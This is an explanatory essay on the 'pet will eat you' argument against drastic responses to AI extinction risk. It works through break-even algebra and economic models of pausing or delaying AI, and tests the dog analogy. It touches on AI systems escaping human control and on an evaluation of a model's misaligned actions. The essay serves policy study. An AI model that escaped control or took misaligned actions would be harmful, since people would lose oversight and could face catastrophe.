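# The "pet will eat you" argument against drastic responses to AI risk

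## What the argument says and which remedies it opposes

The "pet will eat you" argument, or pet argument for short, opposes drastic measures to prevent a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Someone warns you that your pet might one day eat you. You keep it anyway, because the chance is very small and you would certainly lose its company if you gave it up. People reason the same way about AI when they say that a disaster is unlikely, that halting development would certainly do serious harm, and that a halt is therefore not worth it. The pet wording is a label for this pattern of reasoning rather than a quotation from a particular author, though some closely related arguments have known authors.

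The catastrophe at issue is usually existential, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who fear it think that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control. Their fear became front-page news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" (Carl Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. President Donald Trump dismissed the concerns as a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026).

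### The premises and the basic terms

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI is improbable.
2. The proposed remedy is certain to do harm, and the harm is large.
3. An improbable catastrophe does not justify a large and certain harm.
4. So we should refuse the remedy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise that an improbable catastrophe never justifies a large and certain harm is the easiest to attack. Read literally, it would rule out fire insurance, because the premiums add up to a large and certain loss over a lifetime and most houses never burn down. Hardly anyone believes it in that form. A pet owner believes the narrower claim that this disaster is too unlikely, given how bad it would be and the harm prevention would do, to be worth preventing in this way. The narrower claim takes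 into account the size of the disaster, which the numbered premises leave out.

So it helps to keep two words apart. Probability is how likely an outcome is. Severity is how bad the outcome is if it happens. A scratch from a cat is likely and mild; death in the jaws of the family dog is very unlikely and very severe. Decision theorists combine the two in a quantity named expected value. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

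expected value = (probability 1 × value 1) + (probability 2 × value 2) + …

By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand lives is as bad as the certain loss of one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion. This figure is an average, not a forecast, because the mathematicians' work would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everybody and would otherwise make no difference to whether humanity survives.

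The figure shows that a small probability does not by itself settle whether to act. It does not refute the pet argument, though, because Gowers is defending a response that requires little sacrifice. His example is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman is setting up after winning a Fields Medal and leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. The institute requires little more than a few mathematicians changing their subject, whereas the pet argument is about remedies that require people to give up a great deal. Weighing a remedy means counting everything people lose by taking it, including the benefits they forgo and any new risks it creates.

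### The child, and the satire behind it

The most similar documented argument has a child in place of the pet. Its history begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s. In a TIME magazine article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. The forum user jacquesthibs (2023) excerpted the article on 29 March 2023 in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

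Three days later, on April Fools' Day, Matthew Barnett (2023) responded with a parody, *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*, on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a staple subject. Barnett copied the structure of Yudkowsky's article almost sentence by sentence, but called for destroying all human technology, including sharpened stones and hand axes, because a single exception would make civilization more likely to return and start training AI again. Yudkowsky wanted a ceiling on computing power that would fall over the years and government tracking of every graphics processor sold. Barnett replaced these with a falling ceiling on calories and the tracking of gazelles.

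The joke makes a serious point: if any reduction in the probability of extinction justifies any cost, humanity ought to give up fire. Yudkowsky thinks that if people build superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone dies. He never argued from a small chance, so the parody fails as a criticism of him. It works better against people who concede that the probability is low and still demand the halt.

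Portia, a commenter under the post, took it that way. Portia saw "something to this parody" and stated the pet argument nearly premise by premise. Portia objected to people who weigh a horrifying scenario of "low or unknown probability against certain significant damage" and always give the scenario more weight. To Portia this felt like "shooting your own child lest it grow up to kill you one day". In Portia's account, the certain damage falls on the people whose lives AI already saves, and losing AI's help against climate change and ageing may add to it.

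The comment differs from the pet version in two important ways. It groups "low" and "unknown" together, although having no idea whether a dog bites is different from knowing that it is safe. It also uses a child instead of a pet, which makes the remedy look worse. Most people think shooting a child for what it might do someday is wrong regardless of the expected harms and benefits, so the example adds a moral prohibition to the weighing of losses. It is far from obvious that cancelling a training run breaks any such prohibition. The pet version is a fairer test of the reasoning because giving up a pet is simply a loss.

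In the comment, Portia grants that the existential risk "deserves to be taken extremely seriously" and recommends steps whose immediate effects are good in themselves, such as more funding for safety research.

### Three conclusions that speakers run together

Other speakers are less careful about which claim they are making when they oppose a measure against AI risk. They may mean that this remedy demands too great a sacrifice, that no remedy is needed, or that the threat is not real. The pet argument supports only the first claim. It leaves room for milder remedies, since a person who refuses to give up a dog can still buy a leash. It also allows that the threat is real, because its first premise is only that the catastrophe is improbable.

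Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a clear example of the mixture in July 2026. He told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and warned in the same interview that overreaction could slow adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. If the danger is nonsense, a remedy's drawbacks hardly matter, because even a remedy with few drawbacks would achieve nothing. The warning about overreaction is therefore for listeners whom the denial has not convinced.

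The columnist Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that no new regime is needed because existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threats from AI. His main reason is that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, defence and so on, and that rules should follow the uses. This reason doesn't depend on the chance of disaster being small. Lind cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, in support, but the post he quotes is more guarded. Khan wrote that there is no AI exemption from existing laws, and also that new efforts can and must go ahead alongside enforcement.

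Vice President JD Vance has used several arguments at different times. In Paris in February 2025, he argued that regulation could do harm, saying that too much of it might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as Platformer recalls in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In September 2026, when AI companies were asking for rules, he said that their requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. This objection concerns the companies' motives and would apply equally if the danger were large. The Times of Oman (2026) headlined his message to the companies *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*. Yet he did not oppose every remedy. IANS (2026), in *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, reported that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on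 rules that address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China.

Vance came closest to the pet argument in early October, when he compared the alarm about AI and the attempts to regulate it to the official response to Covid-19, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) in *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*. A listener who believes lockdowns did more harm than good will take this as a warning about the harm remedies can do. But the virus was real and killed millions, so the comparison gives no reason to think the danger from AI is imaginary.

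People who do keep the claims apart sometimes combine them in unexpected ways. SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, denies that rogue AI exists but still wants someone to oversee AI systems, as regulators oversee airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. Franzen expects any AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity to be intelligent enough to value it, yet he sees "tremendous value" in political solutions and cooperation within the industry. The blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, accepts that the risk is real, though he sees no realistic path to extinction for at least three years. He opposes a unilateral stop by the leading companies because the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would then take greater risks. His objection concerns whether the remedy would work, so it would hold even if stopping required no sacrifice.

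### The remedies, from mild to drastic

The pet argument's strength depends a good deal on which remedy it opposes, and the proposed remedies differ enormously in what people would have to give up.

The mildest remedies, after research, are published safety frameworks and outside audits. A safety framework is a company's written account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Lind discusses the case for self-regulation made by the legal scholar Aram Gavoor, who uses the term "soft law" for norms that an industry broadly agrees on and the state does not directly enforce. Safety frameworks that companies adopt voluntarily are a form of soft law. Outside scrutiny is part of Amodei's plan. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) notes that the evaluator is METR, an organization that tests AI models, and complains that it has strong ties to both OpenAI and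 Anthropic.

Amodei's larger proposal, in the essay "We must pace the frontier", is to slow the development of the most capable models so that companies and governments have time to find and reduce the dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon said they wanted to do the same. Amodei added that any agreement with China must be either strictly verifiable or so limited that a breach would not threaten the military survival of the side that kept its word. Ronacher shares most of Amodei's observations but opposes the plan because it would leave decisions about a powerful technology to very few American corporations. He would prefer to make them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

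An open letter proposed the six-month pause earlier, in March 2023. It asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but allowed work to resume after the six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The most drastic remedy is an international halt. In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky called for one with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted all large clusters of AI processors shut down, and a readiness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The halt would be long. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from first idea to its present abilities, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half as long. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, renewed the call in their 2025 book *If Anyone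 Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Giving up the pet stands for a drastic remedy, one that removes a danger by giving up most of the benefits of its source. Of the proposals above, only the long halt clearly fits. An audit is closer to taking the dog to the vet, and a six-month pause is closer to leaving it with a neighbour over the holidays, which is inconvenient but temporary. Pacing is harder to classify, because the benefits it gives up depend on how much it slows development and for how long.

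A critic who wants to use the argument against the milder measures has to show that they do more harm than they seem to. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes such a case in an interview that Robert Wiblin introduces. Ball fears that the wrong rules, adopted too early, could lock society into a bad political and economic order. His stated reason is that nobody yet knows enough about the technology. The worry is serious, but it concerns harm that regulation might do, not harm it is sure to do. With uncertain harms on both sides, the critic can no longer contrast an improbable disaster with a sure loss and has to compare probabilities instead.

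The long halt is a suitable target for the argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept that the catastrophe is improbable. Telling them that small risks fail to justify large sacrifices therefore does not answer their case. An opponent has to persuade them that the probability is low, or argue that a halt would demand too great a sacrifice even if the probability is not low.

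## When a costly remedy is worth taking: the calculation

Whether halting AI development is too great a sacrifice depends on how much safer it would make people. Most people would accept a good deal of hardship to remove a 20% chance of extinction, but hardly anyone would to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. The threshold lies somewhere in between, and we can find it with a little algebra.

### The break-even rule

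Suppose a disaster has probability p if nobody acts, and a lower probability q if people adopt the remedy. Let L be the loss if the disaster happens and C the loss the remedy is certain to cause. The remedy can also cause further harm, as when a pause lets a more reckless developer take the lead. Let r be the chance of such harm and M its size. L, C and M must be in the same unit, such as dollars, lives or years of life.

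Without the remedy, the expected loss is pL. With the remedy, people still face the disaster at its lower probability, and on top of that they pay the cost and run the remedy's own risk, so the expected loss is qL + C + rM. The remedy is worth taking when acting has the smaller expected loss:

qL + C + rM < pL

Subtracting qL from both sides gives

(p − q)L > C + rM

and dividing by L gives

p − q > (C + rM) / L

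The right-hand side is the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in the probability of disaster at which the remedy is worth its cost. If a remedy costs 1% of what the disaster would cost, it has to cut the probability by more than one percentage point. If it also has a 5% chance of causing a harm a tenth as bad as the disaster, the necessary cut rises to 1.5 points.

The pet argument relies on a small p and a large C, but neither alone determines whether a remedy is worth taking. A remedy that leaves a 90% chance of disaster at 90% isn't worth adopting, while one that removes most of a 0.1% chance can justify a heavy sacrifice if the disaster would be many thousands of times worse than the sacrifice. A small p does help the argument, because no remedy can remove more risk than there is. When p is below the break-even figure, even a perfect remedy isn't worth taking. Anyone who uses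 the pet argument therefore needs to defend the claim that p is small compared with (C + rM)/L, not just that it is small.

### Why the dog stays

For a dog, economists have put a price on both sides. The American government's measure of L is the value of a statistical life, which officials work out from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk by one in 10,000, they would together pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. That is the main figure the Department of Transportation used for 2021, according to Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

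Carlson, Haeder and colleagues (2020) surveyed nearly 5,000 American dog owners for *Monetizing Bowser* to estimate what a dog's life is worth to its owner. They described a new canine influenza with a 12% chance of killing the respondent's dog within the year, and a vaccine that would lower the chance to 2%. Each respondent was shown a random price between $5 and $3,000 and asked whether they would pay it. The average owner was willing to pay $676 for the ten-percentage-point reduction, which implies a value of $6,760 for a dog's life. *Monetizing Bowser* recommends a higher value of $10,000, partly because the estimate counted every hesitant yes as a no.

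Giving up the dog costs its owner $10,000, and being eaten would be a loss of $11.8 million. Giving it up is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of being eaten is above 0.085%, or about 1 in 1,180, over the rest of the dog's life. The average dog in the survey had about eight and a half years left, so the break-even risk is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year.

Real dogs are nowhere near that dangerous. About 60 million American households, or 48%, own one. At the break-even rate, their dogs would kill around 6,000 people a year, a seventh of the number who die on American roads. Fatal attacks are rare enough that a single one makes the news. The conclusion holds even with much less favourable figures. If a dog is worth $5,000, the bottom of the survey's range, and a human life is worth $16.5 million, the top of the government's, dogs would still have to kill more than 2,000 people a year before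 the average owner should consider giving one up.

### A year's delay to AI

Applying the same calculation to AI requires a specific remedy. The losses from a one-year delay are easier to estimate than those from a long halt, but the result depends heavily on what one thinks would have happened that year without the delay.

The first cost of delay is lost economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI would raise growth from 2% a year, the American average over the past 150 years, to 10%. He chose a high number to be generous about AI's benefits. A year's delay would then forgo eight percentage points of growth. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so each person would lose $6,800. If the economy later catches up, that is roughly the total cost. If a life is worth $10 million, the round figure Jones uses, the delay breaks even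 when it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points.

The economy may never catch up, however, which would leave everyone up to 8% poorer in every later year than they would otherwise have been. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six times a year's consumption. By that measure, losing 8% of consumption every year is as bad as a 1.3% chance of losing all those years, since 8 divided by 6 is about 1.3. This is a high estimate, because it assumes the extra consumption would matter as much to far richer people in the future as it does to people now.

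The answer changes when the harm from delay is measured in deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper on when to build AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of everyone alive. If AI would eventually end these deaths, a year's delay means 62 million more of them, and is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. Slow clinical trials don't reduce this figure as long as the delay also pushes back the end of the trials by a year. Doubt about how many deaths AI would ever prevent does reduce it.

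| What the year's delay costs | Size of the cost | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that the economy later makes up | $6,800 a person | 0.07 points |
| Growth that it never makes up | 8% of consumption in every later year | 1.3 points |
| Every death in the year | 62 million lives | 0.8 points |
| Half of the deaths | 31 million lives | 0.4 points |
| A tenth of the deaths | 6 million lives | 0.08 points |

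The break-even point varies by a factor of nearly twenty across this range, even when the estimate of how dangerous AI is stays the same. Someone who expects AI to bring both permanent growth and an end to dying should add the two losses from delay together and require a cut in risk of about two percentage points. If the delay might backfire, the required cut is larger. For example, a 1% chance of causing a harm a tenth as bad as extinction adds 0.1 percentage points.

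Gowers puts the benefit of a 0.1% cut in risk at eight million expected lives. If that cut required a year's delay, and the delay led to 62 million deaths, the remedy would cause more than seven times as many deaths as it was expected to prevent. A delay might achieve a much larger cut, though. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could, especially in the short term.

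How much a delay could achieve depends on how much risk there is to remove. Suppose a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.8 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, the delay has to remove about a twelfth of the risk, which a year of hard work on safety might do. If the chance is 1%, the delay has to remove four-fifths of the risk. If the chance is 0.5%, no one-year delay can break even by this calculation, however well people use the time.

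### How much a richer life is worth

Several researchers have built fuller models of the choice, and their answers range from accepting almost no risk to accepting almost any, partly because they disagree about how much people gain from becoming very rich. Economists describe this with the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With more curvature, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

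In the simpler of two models in his 2023 paper, Jones imagines an AI that produces 10% growth a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run it for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the living standards it has reached. Another year is worth the risk if growth is larger than the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at six, so society should go ahead, because 10% growth is larger than 1% times six. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises, and society should stop when it reaches ten, where the two sides are equal.

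With logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches one in three. With a curvature of 2 on the usual scale, where logarithmic utility is 1, people should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. And if the AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, they should never switch it on, since 2% times six is more than 10%. Jones calls the two annual risks "completely made up". They illustrate how much small changes in the risk can alter the answer, and they are not estimates of the real danger.

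His other model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI, and finds the largest risk worth taking:

| Curvature of utility | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Except when utility is logarithmic, unlimited wealth is hardly better than fast growth, because well-being has a ceiling. Longer life makes far more difference. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both are chances of dying, so one can offset the other directly. Opponents of a halt who talk mainly about prosperity are therefore relying on their weaker argument. If AI only makes people richer, and utility has the curvature most economists assume, a 5% risk of extinction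 is already too high. The case of a critic who accepts a higher risk and still wants to go ahead depends on AI delivering the medical benefits.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, and leaves out the possibility of making it safer first. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding a pause for safety work and letting the economy grow by other means while AI is delayed. Allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people give up less by not using AI.

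### What a cut in risk costs

Spending on safety is a milder remedy, because AI development continues in the meantime. Jones estimates how much to spend in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. Under the baseline assumptions of his model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk for ten years. Across ten million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%, though it is zero in a third of them.

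These percentages fail the break-even test. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% and money can remove at most half of it. Jones values removing that half at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, more than two and a half times what complete success would be worth. The model in the March 2025 draft appears to compare ten years of benefits with one year of costs. If it counted all ten years of costs, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's starting point still holds, that people should be willing to pay a lot to remove a 1% risk if money can remove it.

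Shulman and Thornley are much more hopeful about what spending can achieve. They consider catastrophes in which nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least five billion people. They propose a package of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The package includes prototype vaccines, better detection of new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

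Shulman and Thornley deliberately use the least favourable figures. The 0.1-point cut in risk lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points, because a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that sum at 7% a year for a decade, as if all the benefit came at the end, leaves $646 billion. This comfortably exceeds the package's cost, and the package would break even at a cut of about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of what it would achieve.

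Most of the difference between these results comes from the assumed cost of reducing risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of US GDP, about $28 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate, a reduction of a tenth of a point costs $11 trillion, nearly thirty times what Shulman and Thornley assume. Neither figure was measured. Jones took the middle of a wide range, while Shulman and Thornley asked readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one of them. Their figure is easier to believe for the early, cheap steps, such as funding research that nobody is doing yet.

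None of this is an argument for halting AI development. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion package. Shulman and Thornley also mention paying researchers to give up work on dangerous technologies, but as an example of a government policy that would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

### Whether future people count

The worked examples so far have counted only people who are already alive or nearly so. Longtermists, who give great weight to people who could live in the distant future, would make L far larger. Jones tries a modest version of this in his 2025 paper. He adds one future generation the size of the present one and counts each of its lives at double the remaining life of an average American, which triples the value of survival. If L triples and the harm from the delay stays the same, the break-even cut for a one-year delay falls from 0.8 points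 to less than 0.3.

Shulman and Thornley advise governments against giving overwhelming weight to the loss of all future generations. Doing so would justify almost any hardship for the living in exchange for a minuscule cut in risk, and a democratic government that acted on this would lose the support of most of its citizens. They also think it is unnecessary, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on reducing the risk than governments do now.

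Concern for future generations can count against a permanent ban on AI. Jones's 2023 paper contains a case in which AI brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate. When he lowers the discount rate, so that later generations matter more, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90%, because a society that never uses AI would deny a longer life to everyone who will ever live. Without the medical benefit, lowering the discount rate pushes the acceptable risk towards zero.

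A delay, by contrast, takes the longer life only from those who die while it lasts. People born afterwards lose very little and have a better chance of being born at all. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait. If so, counting future people strengthens their case, and the present generation loses the most.

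### How fast waiting lowers the risk

Bostrom's own paper is about that generation. He sets future people aside on purpose and asks what would be best for those now alive. On average they have about 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching it now raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, whenever

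(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The figure has attracted a lot of attention, but it depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

People can also choose to develop superintelligence later, so Bostrom then asks how long they should wait while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yearly progress is proportional, so 10% progress lowers a 20% risk to 18% in the first year.

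| Yearly progress on safety | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense when the danger is high and safety research makes steady but slow progress. If the research makes no headway, people die of other causes during the wait while the risk stays the same, and if it goes very fast, a short wait is enough. An earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, gave more cautious numbers, though its author was still surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

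One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He assumes people have 40 years left to live and that one in 40 dies each year until launch. That is about 200 million deaths a year, three times the real number, which he himself gives as 170,000 a day. With the real death rate in the same model, the best wait for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress grows from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age, but the right answer for this case is surely several years.

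The results also depend on other assumptions. The table treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40, but few people value their own lives this way. Bostrom remarks that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. When he discounts later years at 3% a year, the best waits grow longer. At a risk of 50% with no progress on safety, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life today, much of the case for launching early returns.

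The paper has angered people who expect it to be used to justify speeding up AI. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, and Bostrom's calculation gives older people more reason than the young to want an early launch. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote it as a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper explores what follows from a single moral standpoint, which may not be the right one all things considered. That is fair, and it also means that the 97% cannot be used as an estimate of the risk humanity ought to accept.

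### Waiting to find out

The calculation so far includes only one benefit of waiting, that it makes AI safer. Waiting can also help people learn how dangerous AI was to begin with. A nervous dog owner, for example, can have a trainer assess the dog before deciding whether to keep it or give it away.

Suppose a new AI system has either a 20% chance of killing everyone or no chance at all, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Count extinction as a loss of 100 units, a successful launch as a gain of 10, and a year's delay as a loss of 1. Launching now carries an average risk of 10%, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. Never launching is worth 0. Now suppose a year of testing would reveal which kind of system it is. If the tests find no danger, people launch it and gain 10; otherwise, they never launch it. After subtracting 1 for the delay, the expected value is 0.5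 × 10 − 1, or 4. Waiting is the best of the three choices, even though nobody makes the system any safer during the year.

Information has this value only when it could change what people do. If a successful launch were worth 1,000 units instead of 10, people would launch even a system they knew had a 20% chance of killing them, and the year of testing would be wasted. The size of the hoped-for benefit again matters as much as the size of the danger. Jones also cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to adopt a new technology later when the damage from it is irreversible. People who wait can still launch later, but they can't undo the launch of a lethal system.

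Bostrom adds a more realistic kind of test to his model. Each time safety work has lowered the risk by a fifth, developers run a test, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, they improve the expected outcome in all eight scenarios. In one, the average wait grows from 3.9 to 5.1 years and the risk at launch falls by about two percentage points. In another, the average wait shrinks from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results let people launch early, though the average risk is slightly higher.

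The timing of the wait also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can study the finished system directly, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. Safety research would go more slowly during an earlier halt. The plan assumes that the system is harmless while developers are studying it, and that they will hold it back if it fails their tests. Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

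## How far a pet resembles advanced AI

Keeping a dog is a good decision because dogs hardly ever kill their owners. Judging AI the same way requires knowing the probability of disaster, which nobody has measured. According to the pet argument, that probability must be small because AI is like a dog. The strength of this comparison depends on whether AI shares the features that make dogs safe.

### How an argument from analogy works

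Someone who argues from analogy reasons that because two things share some features, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the familiar thing the source and the unfamiliar one the target. In the pet argument, the source is a dog, the target is advanced AI, and the further feature is that people should keep it.

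Similarities and differences between a pet and advanced AI affect the strength of an argument from analogy only if they are relevant to its conclusion, so the number of shared features is a poor guide. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, so a dog and a computer program can be analogous without looking alike.

A series of British court cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows how one relevant difference can decide whether an analogy holds. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger-beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle and had no way to examine the drink beforehand. Judges later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because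 he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the workman's chance to inspect it outweighed the resemblance.

*Analogies and Missing Premises* (Govier, 1989) distinguishes inductive analogies from a priori ones. An inductive analogy uses facts about one thing to predict facts about another. An a priori analogy is an appeal to consistency. Someone who reasons one way about one case should reason the same way about the other, even if one of the cases is imaginary. People can use the pet comparison either way. They may mean that dogs are safe, so AI will be too, or that someone who keeps a dog despite a remote possibility of death can't consistently treat a remote possibility as enough reason to halt AI.

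The pet argument works better as a demand for consistency. Used this way, it is a refutation by logical analogy, which *Logical Analogies* (Govier, 1985) describes as repeating the core of an argument with different content until its weakness is obvious. In one example, the writer Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin because nearly all heroin addicts had smoked marijuana first. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all of them had drunk water first, too. The technique works best when the second argument is clearly parallel and clearly bad. The dog argument meets both conditions against anyone who argues that AI must stop simply because it might kill everyone. Like Barnett's parody of Yudkowsky, it fails against people who think the probability is high.

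The technique can also be used against the pet argument. Suppose a tiger's owner decides to keep it because it will probably never kill anyone and giving it up would certainly be painful. Both premises may well be true, yet few neighbours would accept the conclusion. The dog owner's reasoning has the same form, so its conclusion must be right because of facts about dogs, only some of which are also true of AI.

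### Comparing the dog with AI

People have lived with dogs for more than ten thousand years, and so many households keep one that we can learn a lot about the risk from a single year of deaths and near misses. New AI models have been in use for only weeks or months. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk of its misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are sensible evidence about that model, but a more capable successor would need its own record.

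The record of the whole industry is hardly more informative. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If AI had had a 50% chance each year of killing everyone, humanity would still have had one chance in 16 of surviving. By the usual 5% standard in statistics, survival alone doesn't rule out even that absurd figure. There are much better reasons to reject it, mainly that the early models were weak, but those reasons don't apply to the systems people are worried about. With such a short record, the pet argument loses its best evidence that the chance is small, though this doesn't show that the chance is large.

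A dog might kill one or two people, while AI might kill eight billion, but the benefits of AI would also reach billions of people. If each person's gain from AI outweighs the risk to their own life, the total gain for all eight billion also outweighs the total risk. Scale alone therefore doesn't defeat the argument when only people now alive are counted. It does weaken the argument if one also counts the people who would never be born, or if a loss that nobody can recover from calls for a stricter rule than expected value.

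When a dog kills a child, people can learn from the death. Owners become more careful, breeders avoid certain bloodlines, and lawmakers may step in. Dogs are as safe as they are partly because people have spent thousands of years correcting their mistakes, each of which killed few people. Nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction. This seriously weakens the comparison unless AI fails in smaller ways first and people can learn from those failures.

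A dog also stops growing, so an owner who has lived safely with a full-grown dog for a few years knows roughly what it can do. AI models become more capable with each generation, and their good behaviour so far is evidence about weaker models than the ones to come. This difference is the one that most weakens the pet argument as a defence of building stronger systems, but it doesn't affect the case for keeping the systems people already use.

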